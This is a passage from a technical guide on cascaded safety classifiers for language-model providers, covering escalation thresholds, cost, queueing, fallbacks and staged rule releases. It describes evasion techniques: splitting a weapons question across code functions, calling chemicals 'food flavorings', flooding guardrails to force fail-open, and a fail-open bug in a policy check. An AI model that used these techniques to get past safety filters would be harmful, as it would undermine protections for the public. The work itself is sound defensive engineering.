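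Under the second formula, overall recall can't exceed the first stage's recall. Of the 19 attacks that get through in the invented example, the slow classifier misses nine, and the other ten never reach it. Even a perfect second stage would catch only 90 of the 100 attacks. A provider should therefore set the first stage to miss as few attacks as possible and accept more false positives, since each one only leads to an extra check. In an early two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of the attacks from their internal tests.

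### Choosing which scores to escalate

Classifiers give scores, so the provider has to decide which scores count as middling. GuardChain's CPU classifier gives scores between 0 and 1. By default, the system blocks prompts that score above 0.65, passes those below 0.35 and escalates the rest. This is a band with a margin of 0.15 on either side of 0.5. The false-positive rate now has two parts:

false-positive rate = share of benign prompts above the band + share of benign prompts in the band × f₂

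Recall follows the same formula, with attacks in place of benign prompts and r₂ in place of f₂. Unlike the simple cascade, this design can block prompts that the fast classifier would have passed, because the band extends below the threshold.

A margin that suits one task can be too wide for another. Majhi and colleagues also trained a CPU classifier to detect toxic text, and found that it worked best with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 around that threshold escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20, but a margin of 0.15 escalates scores from 0 to 0.30, a range that includes most harmless text. The default margin sent 99.5% of the toxicity samples to the GPU, so the fast classifier saved almost no GPU work.

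The band doesn't have to be symmetrical. If the scores are true probabilities, the provider can set its edges using the comparison of harms above. With the less harmful attack, the band would run from 0.013 to 0.65. But a score is a true probability only for the mix of prompts used to calibrate it. A classifier calibrated on a test set that is half attacks gives scores that are far too high for traffic in which one prompt in 10,000 is an attack.

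On familiar prompts, widening GuardChain's band by raising the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 barely changed F1, from 0.911 to 0.912, and even with the wider margin only about 2% of prompts reached the GPU. On the unfamiliar collections, the same change raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573, with 20% of prompts escalated. A provider that chose its margin using only the results on familiar prompts would have picked the narrower one and caught fewer new attacks.

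### Mistakes that no score band catches

Even with the wider margin, GuardChain missed most of the unfamiliar attacks. Its first two stages left 2,307 of the 3,196 unblocked, and the neural classifier caught 397 of these. The neural classifier recognised 97.5% of the attacks when it received all of them, but here it received only about 670 prompts in total. At least 1,600 of the 1,910 missed attacks never reached it because the CPU classifier had scored them below 0.35.

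Majhi and colleagues call this confident miscalibration. The CPU classifier scores prompts mainly by their words and character sequences, and these attacks contained few of the ones it had learned to associate with attacks. They count all 2,307 misses as confident, but that is too high because the 397 that the neural classifier corrected must have had scores inside the band.

A detector can be just as confident in its false positives, as Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector was. Even if the system had escalated every score from 0.1 to 0.9, it would have escalated only about 5% of the hard benign prompts from public collections and blocked nearly a third of them without escalating them.

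Widening the band further eventually catches confident errors, but only by escalating a large share of traffic. In a separate experiment with disguised text, Majhi and colleagues increased the margin from 0.05 to 0.35 for one CPU classifier. This raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.82 and the share of prompts escalated from 6% to 55%.

A trained router is a small model that uses the fast classifier's score and simple features, such as prompt length, to decide whether to escalate. On familiar prompts, one such router escalated about 1% and did slightly better than a fixed score band. On disguised text, it escalated only 0.4% and did worse, with an F1 of 0.31 compared with 0.39 for the fixed band. The router had learned from ordinary prompts, where a confident score is usually right.

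The provider therefore needs reasons to escalate that don't depend on the classifier's confidence, such as a match by a broad rule. If the classifier gives a matched prompt a low score, the provider should still escalate it, because the rule may have caught an attack that the classifier missed because of its wording. If the score is high, the match doesn't justify blocking the prompt without a second check. The same trigger words may have caused both the match and the high score, so the provider can't treat them as independent evidence.

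The choice between blocking and escalating can also depend on the prompt's subject or the customer who sent it. In the invented gate test, one rule wrongly matched 6% of security prompts and no everyday ones. The provider could have this rule block everyday prompts but escalate those about security or from a security company's account. If attackers pretended to work in security, the slower classifier would still check their prompts.

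OpenAI's arrangement for biology, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, goes further and escalates inputs by subject alone. A harmful request that looks harmless still reaches the second stage, as long as the filter recognises its subject, but so does every harmless biology question.

Disagreement between two detectors can also reveal errors that one of them makes with high confidence. Majhi and colleagues compared a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that uses word frequencies, with Mamba-130M on familiar prompts. Only 23% of their errors overlapped. The detectors disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so escalating every disagreement would have sent most of these errors to a second check.

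A cascade is meant to avoid running a neural classifier on every prompt, so the two detectors being compared for disagreements must both use little compute. They also need to work differently, but LightGBM, GuardChain's usual CPU classifier, relies on much the same word and character statistics as the SVM. LightGBM made about 200 errors on the familiar test set, and the SVM got only 54 of those prompts right. Escalating their disagreements would have sent about 150 prompts to the slower classifier and left roughly three quarters of LightGBM's errors undetected.

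### A cascade in production: Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor had one classifier that saw only prompts and another that saw only replies. Attackers could scatter a question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to assemble and answer it. They could also have the model call chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless to the second classifier.

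Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the prompt and reply classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt along with the reply as the model writes it. This took 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which escalated about 10% of traffic. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers the protected model produces internally as it processes text. Since the model produces these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no compute.

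The final system works in three steps:

1. The probe scores every exchange continuously while the model is replying. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words), so a single odd token doesn't trigger an escalation.
2. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
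3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and uses the result to decide whether to refuse.

The probe and the classifier make different mistakes, and combining their scores makes use of this. On attacks from human testers, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The drawback is that the probe's score still counts in the final decision, so if it is very high for a harmless exchange, the classifier's score has to be very low to prevent a refusal.

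Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. Refusing every escalated exchange would have raised the rate to 5.5%.

Anthropic's announcement calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of those were presumably real attacks, so the share of harmless queries refused may be lower. Neither breaks the rate down by subject, which would be useful because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, even though all had the same 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary conversations. Chemists and biologists may therefore get refusals much more often than other users.

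The paper compares four versions. Cost is relative to the predecessor, as Cunningham and colleagues implemented it.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
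| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new refusal rate is 87% lower than the predecessor's published rate of 0.38%, which is the reduction Anthropic announced, but about a third lower than the 0.073% given for the predecessor in the table. The paper doesn't explain why the two figures differ. The final version refuses slightly more queries than the two intermediate ones, so its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

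The paper reports a 40-fold cost reduction relative to the exchange classifier alone, but the reduction relative to the predecessor is about 29-fold. According to Anthropic, the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model (Claude Opus 4.0 in its example), while the first generation added 23.7%. Using two stages accounts for only part of the saving. The first cascade cut costs by a factor of 5.4, but the updated larger classifier would have cut them by a factor of three on its own.

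To test the final system, human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. The paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The attackers found one after 30 hours. No attack succeeded on all eight questions.

Testers found one vulnerability in the new system in 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than the predecessor's 13 in 695,000, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The testers found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but this is not conclusive either. Testers in the official programme found no such attack on the version with two external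 classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Sending the prompts that don't match to the slower check

In the cascades above, the second stage mostly clears prompts that the first stage flagged as suspicious. *ALRPHFS* (Xiang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) instead describes a defence for agents that immediately blocks any input that strongly matches a stored pattern and sends everything else to a slower reasoning process.

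The patterns are short descriptions of dangerous behaviour, such as following a third party's injected instructions to give someone unauthorised access. A language model summarises each request or planned action in the same style, and a search program compares the summary with the patterns by meaning and by shared words. If no pattern is close enough, the model reasons about the case, then blocks it if it is clearly harmful and passes it if it is clearly safe. In uncertain cases, the model lets reversible or low-risk actions go ahead and monitors them afterwards, but requires a further check before risky or irreversible ones.

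The slower path here catches attacks that the patterns missed, so the false positives of the two stages add up:

false-positive rate = f₁ + (1 − f₁) × f₂

In this formula, f₂ is the slower stage's error rate on benign inputs that the first stage did not block. Xiang and colleagues tested the system with and without slow reasoning on TrustAgent, a set of agent tasks in which harm can occur without an attacker.

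| Version | Harmful cases that got through | Benign cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching only | 52.12% | 11.32% |
| Pattern matching and slow reasoning | 21.79% | 21.74% |

If pattern matching gave the same results in both runs, slow reasoning caught about 58% of the harmful cases that the patterns missed, but it also blocked about 12% of the benign cases they passed. Adding a slower classifier reduces false positives only if it can overrule a match, and in this design nothing reviews the matches that block.

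Xiang and colleagues rewrote some patterns to prevent wrong matches. One pattern about sharing sensitive information on an outsider's instructions also matched an agent that had reported such an instruction to its user without obeying it. They added the words "rather than merely reporting the content" to exclude such cases. Removing the whole process that generates new attacks and refines the patterns raised the false-positive rate from 21.74% to 34.78%. Because this process does several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much rewording broad patterns contributed.

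### What happens if every warning blocks

A provider without a slower classifier may want to block everything suspicious. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects harmless work. Their guard is a language model that checks an agent's tool calls against a company's policies, such as a limit on the size of bank transfers. It assigns each call one of five levels: pass, monitor, verify, modify or block.

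In the main test, only "block" stopped a call. Shang and colleagues then rescored the same answers as if "verify" and "modify" also stopped the call. The table shows the results for the initial guard, before any training on such policies. An attack counts as successful if at least one forbidden call goes through, and a harmless task counts as blocked if the guard stops any of its calls.

| Answers that stop a call | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks blocked |
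|---|---|---|
| Block only | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Verify, modify and block | 3.18% | 14.58% |

The stricter setting stopped 88 more of the 535 attacks and blocked 59 more of the 535 harmless tasks. That ratio depends on how common attacks are, and they make up half of the tasks in this test. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, the same change would block about 670 more harmless tasks for each extra attack it stopped.

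Shang and colleagues also trained the guard for ten rounds on newly generated cases. When only "block" stopped a call, 8.22% of attacks succeeded and the guard blocked 7.48% of harmless tasks. Under the stricter setting, which treats warnings as blocks, attack success fell to 2.99%, but the share of harmless tasks blocked rose to 12.52%. The trained guard still did better than the initial one on both measures under that setting.

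Escalation could achieve much of the stricter setting's protection with fewer wrong blocks. Suppose a slower classifier checked every case that the initial guard warned about but did not block, and was right 90% of the time on both attacks and harmless tasks (an invented figure). About 4.8% of attacks would then succeed, and the system would block about 4.7% of harmless tasks. Shang and colleagues did not test any verification step, and the real figures could be much worse because cases that lead to a warning are likely to be difficult for the slower classifier too.

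When a case remains doubtful after the second check, the provider can choose a milder response than refusal. OpenAI, for example, sends suspected misuse to an older model, so a wrongly suspected user gets a weaker answer instead of none. An agent could ask its user to confirm a transfer before making it.

For agents, small error rates per call add up over a task. Shang and colleagues also tried the initial guard on recorded tasks averaging about 15 calls each, with only "block" stopping a call. It blocked at least one call in 11 of the 18 harmless tasks. If the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of about 6% per call would produce this result. Eighteen tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, but an agent's guard needs a much lower false-positive rate than a filter that checks a single prompt. At 0.1% per call, it would block at least one call in about 1.5% of harmless tasks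 of this length.

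## Keeping the slower classifier affordable and available

Each escalated prompt occupies the slower classifier while its sender waits, so the provider needs to know how many escalations the service can handle and what to do when there are more.

### Cost and delay per prompt

Every prompt goes through the cheap stage of a cascade, and some also go through the slower one:

average cost per prompt = c₁ + e × c₂

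Here c₁ is the cost of one check by the cheap stage, c₂ is the cost of one check by the slower stage, and e is the escalation rate, the share of all traffic sent to the slower stage. Suppose, with invented prices, that the cheap check costs \$0.01 per thousand prompts and the slower one costs \$1.00. At an escalation rate of 2%, a thousand prompts cost \$0.03, and two thirds of that is for the slower stage. At 15%, they cost \$0.16.

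Average delay follows the same formula:

average delay = t₁ + e × t₂

The slower stage's time, t₂, includes the wait for a free machine as well as the check itself.

In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) used a formula of this kind to design a prompt filter. A conventional classifier runs on a CPU and escalates uncertain prompts to a neural classifier on an NPU, a chip built for neural networks. In a live test with 130 prompts, the CPU stage escalated seven (5.4%). The mean delay was 41.6 ms, close to the 38.9 ms the CPU stage takes alone, but the slowest 5% of prompts took about 76 ms or more.

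Chen set the escalation threshold to minimise errors, with an extra penalty for false positives, while keeping the mean delay under a limit. A limit on the mean does little to protect users whose prompts are escalated from long delays. If each of the seven escalated prompts had taken a second longer, the mean would still have been under 0.1 seconds.

The provider should therefore report the delay of escalated prompts separately. Suppose the fast check takes 20 ms, the slower one takes two seconds, and 2% of prompts are escalated. The mean delay is 60 ms, but 98% of prompts take 20 ms and the rest take just over two seconds. The 95th percentile is also 20 ms, because fewer than 5% of prompts are escalated.

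A cascade can reduce the average delay and still make some cases slower. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) simulated cascades that score students' conversations about mathematics. The best one cut the average delay by 61% compared with using only the large model. But a case that the small model passes on has to go through both models, so it takes longer than it would with the large model alone.

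These delays may also fall mostly on certain users. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, expects small models to escalate more queries in dialects and minority languages, where they are less accurate. Ahuja didn't measure this, but a provider can by breaking down escalations by the same groups it uses for false positives.

Measures that save computing time can also block users. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that aims to complete 90% of its model calls in under 100 ms. The filter rejects prompts above a length limit before they use any GPU time, and these prompts make up 2.1% of production traffic. If their senders get no answer, the length limit alone blocks about four times as many prompts as the 0.5% budget allowed for 50 rules in the earlier example.

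### How a rule that only escalates can overload the service

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, and each slow check occupies one worker (a running copy of the slower classifier) for two seconds. The average number of busy workers is

busy workers = prompts per day × e × seconds per check ÷ 86,400

At an escalation rate of 2%, the workers perform 20,000 checks a day, which takes about half of one worker's capacity. The provider runs two workers to be safe.

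An analyst then adds a broad rule that happens to match a template sent by one large customer's program. The template makes up 13% of traffic. The rule only escalates prompts and doesn't block them, so it passes a gate that counts blocked prompts. The escalation rate rises to 15%, which requires about 3.5 workers.

The table shows how long an escalated prompt waits for one of the two workers. The waiting times come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes prompts arrive at random and checks vary in length around the two-second average.

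| Escalation rate | Workers needed on average | Average wait with two workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.1 seconds |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1 second |
| 8% | 1.9 | 12 seconds |
| 15% | 3.5 | keeps growing |

Waiting times become unacceptable even before the workers reach full capacity. At 15%, the workers are over capacity, because 6,250 escalated prompts arrive every hour and they finish 3,600. After one hour, 2,650 prompts are in the queue, and a new one waits 44 minutes. The queue also holds prompts that other rules escalated, so the bad rule delays users whose prompts didn't match it.

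If the provider refuses every input the workers can't check, a rule that isn't allowed to block anything will still make it refuse at least 6.4% of all traffic. This is why the gate described earlier limits escalations as well as blocks.

The provider can calculate the escalation limit from the number of workers. Suppose traffic at the busiest hour is twice the average, and workers should be busy at most 70% of that hour. Two workers can handle a load of 1.4. Each percentage point of escalation adds a load of 0.46 at that hour, so the limit is about 3%. If the current rules already escalate 2%, all new rules together can add at most one percentage point.

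This limit has to cover escalations from every source, since they all share the same workers. As with blocks, the combined rate is at most the sum of the separate rates. Majhi and colleagues give the escalation rate for a score band as the share of scores that fall inside it, so a provider can estimate the effect of widening a band by counting stored scores first.

The provider can test for wrong blocks with only one copy of a customer's template, but to predict the load on the workers, it has to count the template every time the customer sends it.

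### What to do when the slower classifier can't answer

The slower classifier may also crash, time out or return something unreadable. In each case, as under overload, the provider has four choices.

| Choice | What the user gets | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | A late answer | Nobody needs the answer soon, as with an overnight batch |
| Pass | A normal answer without the check | An attack would do little harm, such as making a chatbot swear |
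| Restrict | An answer from a weaker model, or one without tools | The restriction removes most of the danger |
| Refuse | No answer | An attack would do severe or irreversible harm |

*Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language models, uses the standard terms "fail-open" for a system that lets requests bypass a failed component and "fail-closed" for one that blocks them.

The earlier comparison of harms can help choose between passing and refusing. With no slower classifier available, refusing does less harm if

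p > b ÷ (a + b)

where, as before, p is the probability of an attack, and a and b are the harms from a missed attack and a wrong block. If an attack is five times as harmful as a wrong block, the limit is 17%. If it is 100 times as harmful, the limit is 1%.

For the rule against "ignore all previous instructions", 31% of the prompts that the first version missed but the second matched were attacks. The provider should refuse these prompts when the slower classifier is down. Of the prompts that only the widest version matched, 0.4% were attacks, so the provider should let them through during an outage unless an attack does more than about 250 times as much harm as a wrong block. The provider should therefore choose a fallback for each escalation rule before an outage.

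*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a fail-closed filter that stops developers from sending confidential data to coding agents. It blocks a prompt if its classifier exceeds a time limit (ten seconds by default) or if the classifier's service fails. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a leak is irreversible, whereas a wrong block only inconveniences a developer. This reasoning leaves out how many people a failure affects. Under this policy, an outage blocks everyone if the classifier checks every prompt, but it would block only one prompt in 50 in a cascade that escalates 2% of prompts.

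Software can also fail open by accident. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool, which has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether an action complies with a security policy. The check can end in six ways, five of which allow the action, including when the model's reply is empty or the request fails. Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but they never receive one because the check turns every error into an ordinary approval. A provider can look for such faults by switching off the slower classifier in a test environment and sending prompts that should trigger it.

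Restricted answers are common in other online services. Google's *Handling Overload* describes searching only a small part of a collection when a full search would take too much computing power. In a safety system, the restricted answer also has to be less dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) does this for robots controlled by language models. If its authorisation check fails, the robot can't continue its mission, but it may still take a few approved actions, such as stopping or asking a person for help. Similarly, an agent could keep reading documents but not send or delete anything until the check works again.

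Attackers can overload the slower classifier on purpose, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies such denial-of-service attacks on guardrails. Flooding the classifier gets prompts past the check if the system fails open, or locks out other users if it fails closed. Limiting how many slow checks each account can use reduces both problems.

### When a cascade is worth building

A cascade saves money only if it costs less than sending every prompt to the slower classifier. Ahuja works out when this is possible for general model cascades, in which a small model answers first and a router decides whether to escalate. The calculation uses these quantities:

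- q is the share of queries that the small model gets right.
- u is the large model's error rate.
- δ (delta) is how much the cascade's error rate may exceed u.
- s is the share of the small model's wrong answers that the router escalates.
- κ (kappa) is the cost of running the small model divided by the cost of running the large one, or c₁ ÷ c₂.

The cascade is cheaper if c₁ + e × c₂ < c₂, which is the same as e < 1 − κ. Its error rate also has to stay within the limit:

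(1 − q) × (1 − s) + u × e ≤ u + δ

The first term is the small model's mistakes that the router keeps, and the second is the large model's mistakes on escalated queries. Let e_q be the lowest escalation rate at which the router can meet this limit. Both requirements can hold only if

κ < 1 − e_q

In Ahuja's example, the small model is wrong 40% of the time, the large model is wrong 5% of the time, and the cascade is allowed to be wrong up to 7% of the time. A perfect router, which escalates only queries the small model gets wrong, has to send about 35% of queries to the large model. The cascade can save money if the small model costs less than 65% as much as the large one. A router that chooses at random has to escalate 94% of queries, so the small model must cost less than 5.7% as much.

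A real router falls between these. As an invented example, suppose one escalates 90% of the small model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. It then escalates 48% of queries, and the cascade has an error rate of 6.4%, which is within the limit. If the small model costs a third as much as the large one, the cascade costs 81% as much as using the large model alone. If the small model costs 60% as much, the cascade costs 108% as much and is not worth building.

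Blocking rules cost almost nothing to run, so κ is close to zero and a cascade that starts with rules nearly always saves money. The condition matters more when the first stage is a neural model.

Ahuja combines money and delay into a single cost, but a cascade can reduce one while increasing the other. In Chen's filter, the neural classifier takes 21.8 ms when it handles a prompt by itself, which is less than the CPU stage takes. Measured in delay, κ is about 1.8, so no threshold could make the cascade faster on average than the neural classifier alone. The cascade still keeps about 95% of prompts off the NPU, which is useful if NPU capacity is scarce.

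The condition is also too optimistic if the escalated queries are harder than average for the large model. It also treats all errors alike, whereas a safety filter needs separate limits for missed attacks and for benign prompts blocked by mistake. Ahuja gives a derivation but no experiments.

Adding a third stage may bring little further benefit. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades of different lengths, using eight language models and five sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming. These too were general cascades, not safety filters. At the same budget, cascades of up to two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

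Bouchard's simulations suggest a reason. A third model helped on four of the five sets when an artificial confidence score very accurately predicted only whether the current model was right. The benefit disappeared when the score also reflected how hard the question was for all the models, because the cascade then escalated many questions that the later models got wrong too. A provider with rules, a fast classifier and a slower one should therefore test whether another neural stage helps before paying for it. The result applies less to the rules, which don't use a confidence score.

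### Calibrating the score that decides

Setting a threshold based on the harms or costs of each outcome requires calibrated scores, meaning scores converted into real probabilities using examples with known answers.

In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) calibrated a cascade that finds camera models, lenses and settings in photo-search queries. This cascade isn't a safety filter either. For each token the small model writes, a narrow gap between the probabilities of its top two choices suggests uncertainty. Kotte averaged these gaps over the answer to get an uncertainty score. He then used isotonic regression to fit a step function from scores to observed error rates, which never lets the predicted error rate fall as uncertainty rises.

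Calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed error rates, after grouping queries with similar predictions. It dropped from 12 percentage points to three. The paper's chart of this improvement uses the same queries Kotte used to fit the conversion, so the error on new queries may be higher.

Kotte reports that the cascade cost 31% less than the large model alone, with an F1 of 0.91 against the large model's 0.93. But his formula counts only the large model's cost for an escalated query, although the small model has already processed it. With the small model's cost set at 1, the large model costs 3.02 and the cascade 2.08, so the cascade escalated about 53% of queries. Adding the small model's cost for those queries raises the cascade's cost to about 2.61 and reduces the saving to 13%. With the same correction, one of the uncalibrated methods he compared would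 save only about 2%.

The comparison also doesn't show that calibration improved the choice of queries. Isotonic regression keeps the scores in the same order, apart from creating ties, so any threshold on the calibrated score selects the same queries as some threshold on the raw score. One competing method used the same raw score and had a cost of 2.18 by Kotte's formula, so the difference must come from the methods' thresholds.

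### Comparing the router with random escalation

A cascade can outperform its fast classifier even if the router selects inputs poorly, because some inputs still reach a better model. To test whether the router's choices help, a provider can compare them with sending the same share of inputs to the slower classifier at random.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) made this comparison for a task outside safety filtering, checking whether a document supports a claim. Jev, the inexpensive model mentioned earlier, judged 495 claims, and the cascade escalated Jev's least confident judgments to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy in the table is the mean of the accuracy rates for supported and unsupported claims, averaged over eleven datasets. The random cascade's rate of wrongly accepted claims is calculated from the two models' own rates.

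| Setup | Accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | \$0.05 |
| 30.9% escalated by confidence | 74.0% | 19.2% | \$2.94 |
| 30.9% escalated at random | 73.4% | about 20.4% | \$2.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | \$8.93 |

Both cascades cost about a third as much as Astra, and the sample is too small to show a difference in accuracy between them. Random escalation was slightly cheaper because the claims on which Jev had low confidence cost more to check than average. Escalating by confidence gave higher accuracy at all six escalation rates tested, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, so the router may have a small benefit. However, Do Rosario and Atef chose the thresholds for these rates on the same claims they used for scoring, which favours the router.

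The saving is also relative to Astra. With a threshold chosen on separate claims, the cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and was 0.83 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification and buys from both models' vendors.

Bouchard derived a formula for how much a router gains over random escalation. For two models, the average gain in accuracy over all escalation rates is

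gain = q₁ × (1 − q₁) × (A₁ − ½) − q₂ × (1 − q₂) × (A₂ − ½)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the accuracies of the cheap and the expensive model. A₁ is the chance that the cheap model's confidence score is higher on a query it gets right than on one it gets wrong. A₂ is the chance that the same score is higher on a query the expensive model gets right than on one the expensive model gets wrong.

A score that predicts the cheap model's errors well can still make a poor router if both models tend to get the same queries wrong. Suppose the cheap model is right 80% of the time, the expensive one is right 90% of the time, and A₁ is 0.75. If A₂ is 0.6, the router gains 3.1 percentage points over random escalation. If A₂ is also 0.75, the gain drops to 1.75 points.

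A provider can run the comparison without any random draws if it has both classifiers' decisions on the same test prompts. For recall, the false-positive rate or any similar rate, the expected result of random escalation is

(1 − e) × the cheap classifier's rate + e × the slower classifier's rate

The router should do better than this at the same escalation rate, on prompts that the provider didn't use to choose the threshold.

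Even a crude rule in a safety filter can pass this test easily. If the rules escalate 2% of traffic, including 90 of the day's 100 attacks, a random 2% would include only about two. A stricter test is to compare each new rule or wider score band with a random sample of the prompts that the system doesn't yet escalate. Suppose a wider band would escalate another 3% of traffic. A random sample of that size would contain about 3% of the ten remaining attacks, or roughly one attack every three days. If widening the band catches no more than that, the provider should keep the current band to save the slower classifier's time.

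## Releasing, watching and retiring rules

A false-positive gate tests a rule on stored prompts, but live traffic always includes prompts unlike any of them. A provider can limit the damage from a bad rule by releasing it in stages and keeping a quick way to withdraw it.

### Releasing a rule in stages

A cautious release has three steps, and the provider can go back at any point:

1. The service runs the rule in shadow mode on live prompts.
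2. The rule acts on a small share of traffic, such as 1% of customers.
3. The provider gradually extends it to everyone.

Shadow mode can cover all traffic, so it shows whether the rule matches a template that only one customer sends. A release to 1% of customers would have a 1% chance of including that customer. But only an active rule shows what happens after a block, such as a customer's program repeatedly resending the same request. A partial release should cover whole customers, not randomly chosen prompts. If the rule acted on a random 1% of prompts, a wrongly blocked user would usually succeed on the next try, and nobody would notice a pattern.

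The provider should be able to withdraw a rule without rebuilding the software, which can take hours to compile, test and install. To do this, the provider can keep the rules in numbered versions of a data file and have the running service load the version specified in a setting. An engineer can then withdraw a bad rule by changing the setting back.

Swanda and colleagues describe a Cisco release platform that never changes a version after deploying it. Several versions run side by side, usually at least one in production and one in shadow mode, and a central component sends each customer's requests to the right one. Cisco releases an update by adding a new version and gradually moving customers to it. It rolls back by returning them to the old version, which still makes the same decisions as before.

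New rules go from Cisco's internal prompt store to a staging copy of the service and then to production. Shadow tests are optional for rules, because their effects are fairly predictable, but standard for new classifiers and for changes to the logic that combines results. Before promoting a new version, Cisco compares its false-positive rate, recall and share of flagged prompts with the current version's. The share of flagged prompts is available immediately because it doesn't require labeled prompts. Swanda and colleagues don't say how large a change would stop a release.

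Shadow mode is still risky because the service has to run the rule. In July 2019, Cloudflare, a company whose network delivers and protects websites, released new firewall rules in a simulated mode to measure their false positives. The rules blocked nothing, but they used up all the processing power on its machines worldwide, and traffic fell by as much as 82%. Cloudflare traced the failure to one badly written regular expression. A rule should therefore pass the gate's speed test before it enters shadow mode, and then start on only a few machines.

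Rollback can also cause an outage. Cloudflare (2025) describes one on 5 December 2025 that began when engineers used a kill switch to turn off a set of test rules. The kill switch had worked in earlier incidents, but engineers had never used it on this type of rule, and it triggered an old bug. The change reached the whole network within seconds. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes, until the engineers reversed the change.

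A provider should therefore practise withdrawing every type of rule. Returning to a complete earlier version is safer than switching off one part, which can leave a combination that has never run before. After the outage, Cloudflare promised to release the data it uses for rapid responses to threats as carefully as it releases software. It later built Snapstone, which by default releases configuration changes gradually, monitors them and automatically reverses them if they cause problems.

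Releasing a rule in stages delays protection, which is a serious drawback when an attack is spreading. If the slower classifier has spare capacity, the provider can use the rule to escalate prompts for all customers immediately and introduce blocking in stages.

### What a shadow test shows

Suppose a rule runs in shadow mode on 100,000 live prompts and matches 40. Reviewers judge 36 to be benign and four to be attacks. The rule wrongly flags 0.036% of traffic, so it would pass a gate with a 0.1% limit even though its precision is only 10%.

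The gate can't measure precision at the real base rate, so shadow mode is often the first chance to do so.

This rule should send the prompts it flags to the slower classifier instead of blocking them. If that classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of benign prompts, as in the earlier example, it will block three or four of the four attacks and about two of the 36 benign prompts. In a service with 1,000,000 prompts a day, the rule would add 400 slow checks, which would take about 13 minutes of one worker's time.

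With only 40 matches, the 95% interval for the rule's precision runs from 3% to 24%. If a missed attack is five times as harmful as a wrong block, escalation is the best choice anywhere in that interval. If it is 100 times as harmful, blocking is better when precision is above 8.6%, so the provider needs more matches to decide.

Shadow mode also reveals mistakes that a small offline test misses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an LLM agent in production. One of its rules treats repeated boilerplate as a sign that the agent has made content up. The monitor raised no false alarms on four harmless cases in an offline test, but on its first day in shadow mode, this rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately repeat, and it would have done so every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day by making it distinguish repeated ratings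 from repeated descriptions.

The monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. This suggests that false alarms had become rare, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real failure. The evidence for that is the offline test, where it caught all six bad cases.

Refusal rates need to be measured on live traffic even when large public datasets are available. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two Anthropic systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic the older system refused queries at almost twice the rate of the newer one.

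### Estimating false positives after release

Complaints are a poor measure of false positives, because most people who get a refusal rephrase their prompt or leave. Suppose a set of rules blocks 2,250 benign prompts a day. If one wrong block in 500 leads to a complaint, the provider gets only four or five complaints a day. Companies with a support contract are also more likely to complain than people using a free service.

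A better method is to have reviewers read a random sample of blocked prompts. While attacks are rare,

live false-positive rate ≈ share of all prompts blocked × share of sampled blocks that are benign

If reviewers judge 150 of 200 sampled blocks benign, the estimate is 0.3% × 75%, or about 0.23%. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 0.21% to 0.24%. The sample can be small because it contains only blocked prompts. A random sample of 200 prompts from all traffic would probably contain one blocked prompt or none.

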